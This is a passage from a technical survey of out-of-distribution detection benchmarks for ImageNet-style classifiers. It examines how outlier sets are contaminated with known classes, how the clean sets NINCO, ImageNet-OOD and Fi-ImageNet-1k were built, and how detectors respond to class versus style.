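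In 20 of the 32 clean settings, Balachandran removed the class from the detector's fitting data but did not retrain the classifier, which had already learned that class. The sign was absent in all 20, and the better detector's AUROC was between 81% and 100%. This is good evidence that the fitting data caused the low scores. But it also shows that a benchmark can pass even when the classifier was trained on the outlier class, which is half of the original mistake. The other 12 clean settings took their outliers from other datasets, so no image setting tested a class that was properly withheld from the same dataset. Eight of the text and document settings did, and all eight passed.

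Pretraining can expose a classifier to withheld classes in the same way. Vaze and colleagues note that their vision transformer had trained on ImageNet-21K, including some of the outlier classes, before its final training on ImageNet-1K. They used a network pretrained on scenes for the bird, car and aircraft tests because ImageNet contains overlapping classes. The problem is harder to avoid in ImageNet-X, the benchmark with the Dalmatians and Great Pyrenees. Noda and colleagues divided ImageNet-1K into 500 known and 500 outlier classes for this benchmark, then tested methods based on CLIP, a model that learned from captioned web images. CLIP may have seen many pictures of the outlier classes, even though they are not on the list of known classes.

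The audit of 24 pairs provides little evidence of how common leaks are. Each pair takes its outliers from a different dataset than its training images, so this kind of leak could hardly occur, and the audit mainly measures false alarms. A survey of published benchmarks with withheld classes would be more informative.

A pair can also pass the audit when most of its outliers are mislabelled. One pair uses CIFAR-10 as ID and STL-10 as outliers, although about 90% of the STL-10 images show CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that responded only to class would have an AUROC of about 55%. The ordinary detectors reached 77% to 80%, and the linear model separated the two datasets perfectly, so both must have picked up differences between the sources.

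## Finding known classes hidden in outlier sets

STL-10 passed Balachandran's automatic check as an outlier set for CIFAR-10, even though about 90% of its images show CIFAR-10 classes. Someone has to look at the images to find out what an outlier set contains. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this in 2023 for the sets that researchers commonly use to test ImageNet-1K classifiers.

### How to audit a set

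Their procedure works for any outlier set with a fixed list of ID classes:

1. Draw about 400 images at random.
2. Search each image, including its background, for an object of any ID class.
3. Leave unclear images out of the count.
4. Divide the number of images with an ID object by the number of clear images.
5. Recalculate the detectors' results on the images without ID objects.

A sample of 400 gives a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points when half the images are contaminated, and less when few are.

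| Outlier set | How its makers chose the images | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species that are not ImageNet-21K classes | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the known ones in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the known ones in WordNet | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K classes, filtered by Galil and colleagues | 38.2% |
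| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 360 classes in the 2010 ImageNet competition but not the 2012 one | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 visual patterns | 25.6% |
| Textures, reduced | The same, without four patterns that match ID classes | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that a ResNet-50 had trouble rejecting | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Photographs that human labellers judged to be outliers | 4.9% |
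| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. One is **categorical contamination**, where a class in the source dataset is the same as an ID class or falls within one. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class, and ImageNet-1K has a "hay" class. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which belong to ImageNet-1K's "mushroom" class.

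In **incidental contamination**, the source class is a legitimate outlier, but the image also contains an ID object. A photograph filed under "sky" may show an airplane, which is an ImageNet-1K class. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and many images of the "striped" texture show a zebra.

Comparing class names, the first step in building SC-OOD, removes only some of the categorical contamination. Removing four patterns from Textures lowered its contamination rate only from 25.6% to 20.0%. Even the WordNet hierarchy misses some cases. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in WordNet, but most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are an ID class. Galil and colleagues' filtered set still contained "orange tree", although "orange" is an ID class.

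SSB-easy has a higher rate than SSB-hard, although its classes are further from the known ones in WordNet. A photo of a distant class can still contain an object from a known class.

### How reliable are the rates?

The contamination rates depend on how many images the auditors left out as unclear. Bitterwolf and colleagues say this was at most 6.7% of any sample, but the sizes of their cleaned samples suggest a higher share. For SSB-hard, 208 of 400 images remained after cleaning. A contamination rate of 41.6% implies that about 148 of the removed images showed a known class, which leaves 44 unclear images, or 11% of the sample. The true rate in the sample would be 37% if all the unclear images were genuine outliers and 48% if none were.

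Auditors can also overlook known objects, since they have to keep 1,000 classes in mind. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) reports a second team's recheck of 474 ImageNet-1K validation images that annotators in an earlier project had marked as showing no ImageNet-1K class. Using reverse image search and model-generated descriptions, the team found a known class in 197 of them and could not settle another 72. The 2023 audit had different auditors and images, so this error rate does not apply to it directly, but it suggests that the rates in the table are more likely to be too low than too high.

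### Are stronger models penalised?

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that contamination penalises better models. One of their examples is a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it. Another shows an empty desert road with a pole, an ID class, beside it. A vision transformer recognises the pole with an MSP above the 38% threshold, which counts as a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 misses the pole and is scored as correct for rejecting the image.

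In principle, this effect could reverse a ranking. Suppose 57% of the images in an outlier set show known classes, as in Species. A strong detector accepts 90% of those images and 10% of the genuine outliers, while a weak one accepts 40% of each. The strong detector's FPR@95 would be 0.57 × 90% + 0.43 × 10%, or 55.6%, and the weak detector's would be 40%. The weak detector would rank higher on the benchmark, although it accepts four times as many genuine outliers.

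Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how much contamination mattered by comparing results before and after cleaning. The table shows FPR@95 for a vision transformer with two detector scores.

| Set | Score | Whole sample | Cleaned sample | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | MSP | 66.2% | 40.7% | 25.6 |
| Species | Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% | 33.2 |
| Places | MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% | 19.6 |
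| Places | Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% | 26.3 |

On Places, the two scores looked almost equally good before cleaning, but Mahalanobis was about eight points ahead afterwards, so contamination had been hiding most of its advantage.

The larger gain for Mahalanobis might suggest that it recognised more of the hidden objects and was penalised for doing so. The Species counts show otherwise. The sample contained 228 images of known classes and 172 genuine outliers. MSP accepted 195 of the 228, or 86%, while Mahalanobis accepted only 170, or 75%. Mahalanobis gained more from cleaning because it was much better at rejecting the genuine outliers. In terms of the contamination formula,

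gain = c × (acceptance rate of hidden ID images − true FPR)

so a low true FPR increases the gain even if the detector accepts fewer hidden images.

More accurate classifiers do not consistently accept more hidden images either. With MSP on Species, the BiT-m classifier, which is 82.3% accurate on ImageNet-1K, accepted 86% of them. The most accurate classifier in the audit, at 87.2%, accepted 80%. Both are more accurate than the ResNet-50 in the desert-road example, so the penalty might still appear over a wider range of models. That example shows that the penalty can occur for individual images, but these counts provide no evidence that it usually determines which model scores best. There is better evidence that contamination makes good and mediocre detectors look alike.

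### Testing the contamination formula

By the formula used earlier for Tiny-ImageNet, a perfect detector of new classes would have an FPR@95 of 54.2% on Species (0.57 × 95%) and 56.5% on Places (0.595 × 95%). These minimums assume that the detector accepts 95% of hidden ID images, the same rate as for ordinary ID images.

Recent detectors score much better than the formula predicts for a perfect detector. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 post-hoc detectors each. The most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, is a vision transformer with 305 million parameters. With the best detector for each set, it reached an FPR@95 of 40.2% on Species and 25.3% on Places. Seven of the eight classifiers were below the predicted FPR@95 floor on both sets, and one reached 17.8% on Places. EVA02-L also exceeded the predicted AUROC ceiling of about 70% on both sets, with 88.4% on Species and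 94.6% on Places.

Before drawing conclusions about the hidden images, it is worth checking whether the 2023 rates apply to the 2026 tests. There are three differences:

- **The outlier images.** Bitterwolf and colleagues describe Species as 700,000 images and Places as 9,822. Rozumnyi and colleagues used 10,000 of each, so their versions may contain a different share of known classes.
- **The ID images.** Rozumnyi and colleagues removed 1,635 mislabelled or ambiguous images from ImageNet-1K's validation set. Such images often score low, so removing them raises the threshold. But the new threshold would still accept at least 91.9% of the original 50,000 images, which would lower the predicted floors only to 52.4% and 54.7%.
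- **The choice of detector.** Picking the best of 21 detectors for each set favours whichever one rejects the most images, including those that show known classes.

Both papers tested the same SwinV2 classifier, so their results are roughly comparable. Its best FPR@95 on Textures fell from 34.5% in the 2023 sample to 28.0% in 2026. Both figures come from the same 5,640-image collection, so this fall must come from the new ID set, the additional detectors and sampling error. The rate fell more on Species, from 59.2% to 50.2%, and more still on Places, from 46.9% to 35.2%, so the Places images in particular may differ from those in the audit.

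Textures and ImageNet-O provide a better test because the two papers used versions of the same size. Rozumnyi and colleagues also ran EVA02-L on the cleaned 2023 samples, so the formula can be solved for the share of hidden ID images that the detector accepted:

acceptance rate of hidden ID images = (FPR on the full set − (1 − c) × FPR on the cleaned sample) / c

For Textures, this is (21.2% − 0.744 × 9.7%) / 0.256, or about 55%.

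| Set | Predicted floor | EVA02-L, full set | EVA02-L, cleaned sample | Hidden ID images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 24.3% | 21.2% | 9.7% | about 55% |
| ImageNet-O | 19.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% | about 41% |
| SSB-hard | 39.5% | 33.1% | 24.0% | at most 46% |
| SSB-easy | 50.7% | 30.0% | 7.3% | at most 50% |
| Species | 54.2% | 40.2% | 15.1% | at most 59% |
| Places | 56.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% | at most 36% |

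The last four rows give upper limits because a different detector was best on the cleaned sample. The detector that was best on the full set must have done worse on that sample, so fewer accepted images can be attributed to hidden objects. These limits also assume that the audit's contamination rates apply to the 2026 sets, which is doubtful for Species and Places.

Sampling error makes each figure uncertain by ten points or more, but none is close to 95%. On Textures and ImageNet-O, where the comparison is most reliable, EVA02-L accepted only about half of the images that show a known class. The "floor" is therefore a lower limit only for a detector that recognises every known object as easily as in an ordinary ID image.

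Small or partly hidden objects are a likely reason. A pole beside a road takes up few pixels, and a close-up of stripes may show only part of a zebra. ImageNet-1K photographs usually have one main subject, so a classifier trained on them may have little confidence when a known object is in the background.

This explanation fits categorical contamination less well. In a photograph of a fungus or a hayfield, the known class is usually the main subject. A detector that rejects such a photograph may be reacting to an unfamiliar species of mushroom, or to differences between iNaturalist and ImageNet photographs. Neither paper reports separate acceptance rates for categorical and incidental cases, which would help distinguish these explanations.

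In either case, a result below the floor is not evidence of better new-class detection, because part of the detector's score comes from rejecting images of known classes, which do not belong in the outlier set. If small objects are the cause, the problem may also get worse over time. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a model that learns to recognize background objects would accept more of these known-class images, which would raise its measured FPR@95.

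### Why researchers still use these sets

Contaminated sets remained in common use after the audit. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tests on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, following a 2021 protocol that it says provides "de-duplicated subsets". The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) states that rigorous filtering ensures that no samples in these four sets overlap with the ID classes. The audit, which did not cover SUN, showed that this is nearly true of iNaturalist, but it found known classes in a quarter of Textures and more than half of Places.

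SSB-hard has become a standard test of near-OOD detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses 49,000 of its images, from 980 classes, alongside the hand-checked NINCO. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) uses the same pair, citing established protocols. *probly* (2026) describes NINCO as a response to contamination in existing sets, and SSB-hard's classes as similar to the ID classes but disjoint from them. However, SSB-hard includes the class "rainbow lorikeet", and "lorikeet" is an ID class.

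Other researchers have taken the audit into account. *ICONIC-444* (2026) repeats the distinction between categorical and incidental contamination and cites such contamination as a reason for creating a new dataset of 3.1 million images. Rozumnyi and colleagues report results on both full and cleaned sets, but they rely on the 2023 inspections rather than a new audit of the outlier sets.

It is reasonable to class SSB-hard among the harder outlier sets, although contamination exaggerates its difficulty. *OpenOOD v1.5* groups ImageNet outlier sets by how difficult they are for detectors, on the grounds that 1,000 varied classes make it hard to define "near" by meaning. SSB-hard is still difficult after cleaning, with an FPR@95 for EVA02-L of 24.0% on the cleaned sample, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 9.7% on cleaned Textures.

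However, difficulty alone is a poor guide to which sets are near-OOD. On the full sets, SSB-easy looked almost as hard as SSB-hard, with an FPR@95 of 30.0% compared with 33.1%. After cleaning, the figures were 7.3% and 24.0%. Someone who sorted the full sets only by detectors' results would have classed SSB-easy as near-OOD because of the known objects in its images.

Large contaminated sets can still reveal big differences between models. ResNet-50, for example, had the worst FPR@95 of the eight classifiers on Species and Places, as it did on NINCO. Such sets are less reliable for choosing a detector. For EVA02-L, cleaning changed which detector had the lowest FPR@95 on 7 of the 11 sets.

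Some of those changes are probably due to chance, because the cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images. For SSB-hard, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 points, too wide to distinguish closely scoring detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results on the cleaned samples alongside those on the original sets. Comparing the two shows whether contamination could have affected a conclusion, but ranking detectors with similar scores requires a larger clean set.

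## Building a clean outlier set for ImageNet

Researchers have built three outlier sets for ImageNet-1K that are meant to exclude known classes: NINCO, from the team that ran the 2023 audit; ImageNet-OOD, from 2023; and Fi-ImageNet-1k, from September 2026. The teams used different image sources and relied on human inspection to different degrees.

| | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
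| Main source | Wildlife and food photographs | ImageNet-21K | ImageNet-1K's validation set |
| Images | 5,879 | 31,807 | 655 |
| Classes | 64 | 637 | 522 |
| Images that people checked | All | Examples from each class, plus the 1,000 most similar to ID images | All |
| Living things | At least 37 classes | No animals | 58% of images show animals |
| Best FPR@95, EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
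| 95% margin of error | ±1.0 points | ±0.4 points | ±3.7 points |

The FPR@95 figures come from Rozumnyi and colleagues and use the best detector for each set. The margins reflect only the number of images, not the choice of classes, and a set with other classes could give a quite different result.

### NINCO: inspecting every image

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", as follows:

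1. Choose candidate classes. Of the final 64, 35 come from Species, 7 from a collection of food photographs, and the rest from Places, smaller object collections, iNaturalist and other websites.
2. Compare each candidate with every name of every ID class, using WordNet definitions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia. This is the strict reading that ruled out the Sumatran orangutan.
3. Look at every image and remove it if an ID object is even partly visible, or if there is any doubt.
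4. Remove images that do not show the outlier itself, such as photographs of animal tracks.

Bitterwolf and colleagues did the inspection themselves instead of paying crowd workers, so that they could research doubtful cases and decide similar ones the same way. This limits the size of the set. They also picked varied, difficult classes by hand, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might be shown. An average over NINCO therefore depends on their choice of 64 classes. They recommend publishing the result for each class, so that readers can look up the kinds of outlier that matter to them.

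The inspectors saw a vision transformer's five most likely classes beside each image, to help them remember the 1,000 ID classes. This may have made them more likely to miss ID objects that the model also missed, so any contamination left in NINCO probably consists of such objects. Images containing them would do little harm to that model's score but could lower the score of a better model that recognises them.

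NINCO also comes with 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as plain colours and noise, which need no inspection because they cannot contain a known object. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a detector as failing one of these tests if it accepts more than 10% of the images. With one vision transformer, ViM rejected every black image but accepted every white one, and a camera fault could easily produce either kind.

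### ImageNet-OOD: staying within ImageNet

Most NINCO classes are living things, and many of the photographs come from naturalists. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD to separate the effects of new classes from those of new styles, object that a set like this may differ from ImageNet in ways a detector can exploit. They took their outliers from ImageNet-21K, whose images came from the same collection process as the ID images. The price is a class list that overlaps with the ID classes in many places, which they reduced in six steps:

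1. Start from the processed version of ImageNet-21K, and remove the ID classes along with their ancestors and descendants in WordNet.
2. Remove every class below "organism". WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones, so its links are unreliable here. "Herbivore", for example, is not an ancestor of cattle. After this step, 5,074 candidates remained.
3. Keep only "sister classes", which share a direct parent with an ID class. The sisters of "microwave" include "oven" and "coffee maker". This left 2,874.
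4. Compare each sister class with its ID relatives by looking at example images, and pick 1,000 classes that are clearly different.
5. Widen each ID class to the broadest category that contains no other ID class, and remove candidates that fall inside it. This deals with the classifier that learned "animal" instead of "dog".
6. Examine the 1,000 remaining images that a neural network finds most similar to ID images, and remove indistinguishable images and whole classes that cause confusion.

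Step 3 reduces the number of comparisons from over five million (5,074 candidates against all 1,000 ID classes) to 13,831 by comparing candidates only with sister classes. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours selecting classes, which allows at most about five seconds per pair.

The saving depends on the assumption that classes in different branches of WordNet rarely look alike. This assumption failed for "aqualung", a breathing apparatus that is far from "scuba diver" in WordNet. The class passed the pairwise comparison, and Yang and colleagues caught it only in step 6, which covered about 3% of the images.

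Rozumnyi and colleagues say that the makers of ImageNet-OOD inspected every image, but the procedure above does not support this. The final review took six hours, which would be 0.7 seconds per image if it had covered the whole set. Checking classes by example removes categorical contamination better than incidental contamination, and some of the remaining classes are prone to incidental contamination. For example, "pet shop" images may include dogs, and dozens of dog breeds are ID classes.

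The organism rule also left gaps. The published class list still contains nine occupations, including nurse, beekeeper and astronaut, and several dozen fruits and vegetables, such as mango and asparagus. It contains no animals, although ImageNet-1K has 59 bird classes alone. A good result on ImageNet-OOD is therefore no evidence that a detector would notice an unfamiliar bird, and NINCO is the better choice for testing that.

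Sharing a source with ImageNet also brings back the pretraining problem, because many of the best ImageNet-1K classifiers were first trained on ImageNet-21K with its labels. EVA02-L was trained this way, and its best FPR@95 is nearly the same on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. DINOv3-7B learned from unlabelled images, and Rozumnyi and colleagues then trained only a final layer on ImageNet-1K. Its best FPR@95 is close to EVA02-L's on NINCO, at 18.1%, but much higher on ImageNet-OOD, at 38.4%. EVA02-L's earlier exposure to ImageNet-21K is a plausible reason for the difference, but there may be others. ResNet-50 was not trained on ImageNet-21K either, yet its results on the two sets are only about five points apart, at 59.4% and 64.1%.

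### Fi-ImageNet-1k: outliers among the ID images

Rozumnyi and colleagues took their outliers from ImageNet-1K's own validation set, using mislabelled images that show nothing from the 1,000 classes. These images went through the same collection process as the correctly labelled ones, so differences in source should be of little help to a detector.

The candidates came from the ReImageNet project, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images, drawing boxes around the known objects that stood out at first glance. If they found none, they could choose "None of ImageNet classes", but if they had any doubt, they were supposed to choose "Not sure".

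These two marks produced 2,597 candidates. For each one, new annotators had five sources of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that could name an ID class or propose any other label;
- a reverse image search, which sometimes found the original photograph and its caption;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the ID classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image;
- the ID classes to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved other images with the same original label.

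One candidate originally labeled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. Before accepting it as an outlier, the annotators had to rule out electric rays and the lookalikes from the last two sources.

In the first stage, two annotators independently labeled every image as "outlier", "ID" or "ambiguous". To label an image an outlier, an annotator had to name what it showed and find no ID object anywhere in it. In the second stage, the team accepted every label both annotators agreed on. A third annotator joined them for the disputed images, and if the three could not agree, the image was labeled ambiguous.

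| ReImageNet's mark | Candidates | Outlier | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the classes | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Not sure | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Only a quarter of the candidates became outliers. Using the "None" images without a second check would have produced a set in which at least 42% of the images show a known class, about the same share as in SSB-hard.

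The verdicts also cast doubt on Volkov and colleagues' count of 1,886 validation images (3.8%) without any ID object. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed 655 such images, and the total would be 1,635 even if every ambiguous image were an outlier. Volkov and colleagues are still checking their annotations, so their count may change.

Requiring annotators to name every outlier makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also excluded more than a third of the candidates, either because the annotators could not settle on a label or because the image was too poor to judge. A deployed classifier will encounter such images too, and Fi-ImageNet-1k doesn't test how a detector handles them.

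### Giving a model the names of outliers

None of the 30 classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested comes close to solving Fi-ImageNet-1k with an ordinary detector. The lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, for DINOv3-7B. EVA02-L's best was 65.0%, nearly four times its result on NINCO. The results are less extreme in AUROC, where EVA02-L reaches 84.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 96.7% on NINCO and 83.3% on the contaminated ImageNet-1K-OOD.

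Vision-language models such as CLIP offer another approach. They turn images and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared directly, so a user can add the names of possible outliers to the 1,000 ID names. For an image x and a name t, let cos(x, t) be the cosine similarity of their lists, and let

a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t) / 0.01)

The detector score, from an earlier method called NegLabel, is the share of the total that goes to ID names:

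S(x) = (sum of a over ID names) / (sum of a over ID names and outlier names)

Suppose a photograph shows a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel. "Weasel" is an ID class, and its similarity to the image is 0.30. If the only other relevant name on the list is "wolverine", with a similarity of 0.27, the score is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%, and the tayra looks in-distribution. If the list includes "tayra", with a similarity of 0.33, the score drops to 1/(1 + e³), or 5%, even though the image's similarity to "weasel" is still 0.30.

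Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several word lists. The table gives FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k for the best model, SigLIP2-g, and the mean over eight models. The first row shows the best detector that uses only ID names. The list of 500 categories uses a slightly modified score.

| Outlier names | SigLIP2-g | Mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet words unlike any ID name | 68.9% | 74.6% |
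| 500 outlier categories from a language model | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| 20 lookalikes for each ID class from GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| WordNet words and lookalikes together | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| The 522 true names | 6.0% | 13.8% |

Nobody could use the last list in practice, because it contains the answers, but it helps show whether the poor results come from the models' image features or from the words in the other lists. If the models could not tell a tayra from a weasel, supplying the right name would not help. It helps a great deal, so the image features must already contain most of the necessary information, and the usable lists fail because they lack the right words.

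With the true names, Fi-ImageNet-1k is even easier than ImageNet-OOD, where the eight models average 17.0%. With the lookalike list, Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder, at 58.6% against 55.5% for ImageNet-OOD. Much of Fi-ImageNet-1k's difficulty therefore comes from which names the detector is given for possible outliers, and less from how similar the images look.

This conclusion applies to outliers that have a name. The annotators kept only images they could identify, often with help from GPT-5.4, which favours objects that models trained on web text can recognise. Using the true names also makes the task closer to ordinary classification, with 1,522 possible answers and no unknown classes.

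A longer list does not easily close the gap. Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled ten sets of lookalikes from GPT-5.4, which gave about 74 names per ID class. On NINCO, the mean FPR@95 fell from 49.9% with 5 names per class to 40.6% with 60. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, it levelled off near 59% with 20 to 40 names and rose to 60.9% with all of them. This may be because, under the formula, every extra name can also match ID images and lower their scores, which forces the threshold down. The number of names alone does not seem to be the obstacle, though a newer language model might write a more accurate list.

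### Is a harder set a better one?

Rozumnyi and colleagues present difficulty as the main strength of their set. Good detectors are hard to tell apart on an easy set, but a set can be hard for reasons unrelated to detector quality.

Labelling errors are one such reason, as SSB-hard showed, but they cannot explain most of the difficulty here. Suppose EVA02-L accepted 95% of any hidden ID images and 16.9% of the genuine outliers, the same rate as on NINCO. By the contamination formula, 62% of Fi-ImageNet-1k would have to be mislabelled to produce an FPR@95 of 65.0%. That is very unlikely after three stages of checking, even though annotators who are not biologists find it hard to tell species apart.

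Close relatives of ID classes also make the set harder. The annotators marked 358 of the 655 images (54.7%) as "fine-grained", meaning that the object is a near relative of its original label. Examples are a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx and a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. The other 297 include a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb". When vision-language models had only the ID names, their mean FPR@95 was 83.1% on the fine-grained images and 75.6% on the others, both above the 60.9% on NINCO.

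This may be a result of how the images entered ImageNet, where people accepted each one as an example of an ID class. Rozumnyi and colleagues go too far in saying that this history guarantees that the images are visually difficult. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), labellers only had to confirm one proposed label per image, rather than choose among 1,000 classes. Someone who is shown a fish and asked whether it is an electric ray may say yes without knowing what else it could be. Labellers also accepted an image of sky as wool, which is better evidence of a careless check than of a close resemblance.

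ImageNet's training images went through the same process as its validation images, so they probably contain similar mistakes. If 1.3% of them also show nothing from the 1,000 classes, that is about 17,000 training images. It may be unfair to penalise a classifier for treating a tayra as in-distribution if it was trained on other tayras labelled "weasel". Many images in Fi-ImageNet-1k would not qualify as outliers by the reasoning that kept Sumatran orangutans out of NINCO.

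Results from Volkov and colleagues fit this explanation. On validation images with one known class where the old and new labels agree, EVA02-L is right 96.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 80.9%. On the 2,763 images where the labels disagree, GPT-5.4 does better, at 46.1% compared with 35.6% for EVA02-L. EVA02-L seems to have learned some of ImageNet's labeling mistakes. The comparison may overstate GPT-5.4's accuracy, because the annotators could see suggestions from similar models. Volkov and colleagues also make no claims about the training set, which is known to differ somewhat from the validation set.

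Whether a user needs these images rejected depends on how they use the classifier's answer. Recording a black-footed cat as a lynx is a serious error in a wildlife survey, but someone searching a photo collection for trains will hardly care that a locomotive is diesel. The definitions of new-class detection and failure detection both ignore this difference and require the detector to reject the locomotive. The annotators' marks make it possible to report results on the fine-grained images separately, which would let each user look at the relevant figure.

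A detector that rejects outliers also rejects some images of known classes. In a collection with the same mix as ImageNet's validation set, about 13 of every 1,000 images would be outliers of this kind. At the usual threshold, EVA02-L's best detector would flag about 5 of them, along with 49 images of known classes, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A survey team with time to review all 54 flagged images might accept that, but most users of a photo search would not.

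Some of the hardest classes in NINCO better justify including difficult outliers. One of the best detectors in the 2023 paper accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions. Yet a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of the same images correctly. The detector also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which the classifier confused with bagels. In both cases the photographs contain enough information to tell the classes apart, and almost any user would notice the mistake with doughnuts.

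### Letting WordNet decide

All three sets took many hours of human work. A less laborious method sorts whole classes into ID and OOD by how similar their names are in meaning. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) tried this with a scene classifier trained on Places365 and used ImageNet-1K as the source of outliers, reversing the two datasets' usual roles.

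They started from the observation that many ImageNet images have an acceptable label among the scene classes. The classifier labelled an image from ImageNet's "alp" class as "mountain", and one from "mountain tent" as "campsite". If the detector accepted these images, a benchmark that treated all of ImageNet as OOD would count both as errors, although a user would be satisfied with the labels. These cases differ from the tayra because an alp is a mountain.

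Recalcati and colleagues linked each scene to an entry in WordNet, partly by hand, and calculated its similarity to every ImageNet class. They averaged three measures. The first, called Path, is 1/d, where d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two entries. The second, Leacock–Chodorow, is a logarithmic version of the same distance. The third, Wu–Palmer, also takes into account how specific the entries are:

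Wu–Palmer = 2 × depth of the closest common ancestor / (depth of the first entry + depth of the second)

These measures can disagree about which pair of entries is closer. Two broad entries at depth 3 with a common parent at depth 2 are two links apart, so Path gives 0.50 and Wu–Palmer gives 4/6, or 0.67. Two specific entries at depth 12 with a common ancestor at depth 10 are four links apart, so Path falls to 0.25 while Wu–Palmer rises to 20/24, or 0.83. If each measure's cut-off fell between its two values, Path would make only the first pair ID and Wu–Palmer only the second.

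Averaging the three measures counts path length twice, because two of them depend only on it. Leacock–Chodorow can also exceed 1, which gives it more influence on the average. For a later analysis in the same paper, Recalcati and colleagues used only Path and Wu–Palmer, because unbounded measures could dominate the others.

They varied the cut-off and compared the results with hand-assigned labels, but did not build a separate benchmark for each measure. The table shows AUROC for three detectors. OODL fits a separate model to features from one of the classifier's layers.

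| How ImageNet classes became ID | ID classes | MSP | Largest logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name as a scene (removed from the test) | 32 | 64.4% | 69.8% | 71.3% |
| WordNet, strictest cut-off | 56 | 64.0% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| WordNet, middle cut-off | 90 | 63.4% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| WordNet, loosest cut-off | 140 | 62.3% | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| By hand | 356 | 69.6% | 75.9% | 67.5% |

OODL has the highest AUROC with every automatic assignment and the lowest with manual labels. The labels may not be the only cause of this reversal, since the manual version also includes tens of thousands of images from SUN, another collection of scenes.

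People found more than twice as many ID classes as the loosest cut-off did, mainly because they counted an ImageNet class as ID if its objects typically appear in one of the scenes. WordNet's hierarchy captures such links poorly. A bed is a piece of furniture and a bedroom is a room, so the two are far apart in the hierarchy, even though a photograph of a bed usually shows a bedroom.

The manual rule also has a weakness. The scene classifier tends to label pets "veterinarian's office" wherever they are, probably because that class has so many pictures of animals. If the benchmark counts dogs as ID because they belong in such an office, a detector gets credit for accepting a photo of a dog on a lawn that the classifier mislabeled. Recalcati and colleagues suspect that such errors inflated the results of MSP and the largest logit.

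Both versions also sort whole classes, so they cannot separate a bed in a bedroom from a bed in a shop window. Recalcati and colleagues conclude that images should be sorted individually, and automatically because manual inspection is impractical. Bitterwolf and colleagues had argued the year before that automation cannot produce a set that is both clean and difficult. A program that could remove every ID image and keep every hard outlier would already solve the detection task that the benchmark is supposed to test. A weaker program would discard the outliers it mistakes for ID images, which are the ones a difficult benchmark needs.

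Newer models have weakened this objection without removing it. Volkov and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators rechecked difficult images where GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had disagreed with them. In about half the cases, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. In the rest, they were right and the model was wrong. A model of that quality can flag images for review, but people still have to decide what the images show.

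## Testing whether detectors respond to class or to style

A clean outlier set establishes which images a detector should reject, but it cannot show whether the detector rejects them because of their class or their style. To find out, researchers need test images in which class and style vary independently.

### Crossing new classes with new styles

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment in *Generalized ODIN* with DomainNet, a collection that shows the same 345 classes as photographs, sketches, infographics and quick line drawings. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes and kept the other 172 as new classes, so every other group of images had a new class, a new style or both. They counted all of these groups as outliers, so the AUROC figures below show how well each detector detected each kind of change.

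| Test images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| Sketches, known classes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| Sketches, new classes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| Infographics, known classes | 79.6% | 82.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| Infographics, new classes | 82.1% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90.9% |
| Line drawings, known classes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
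| Line drawings, new classes | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |

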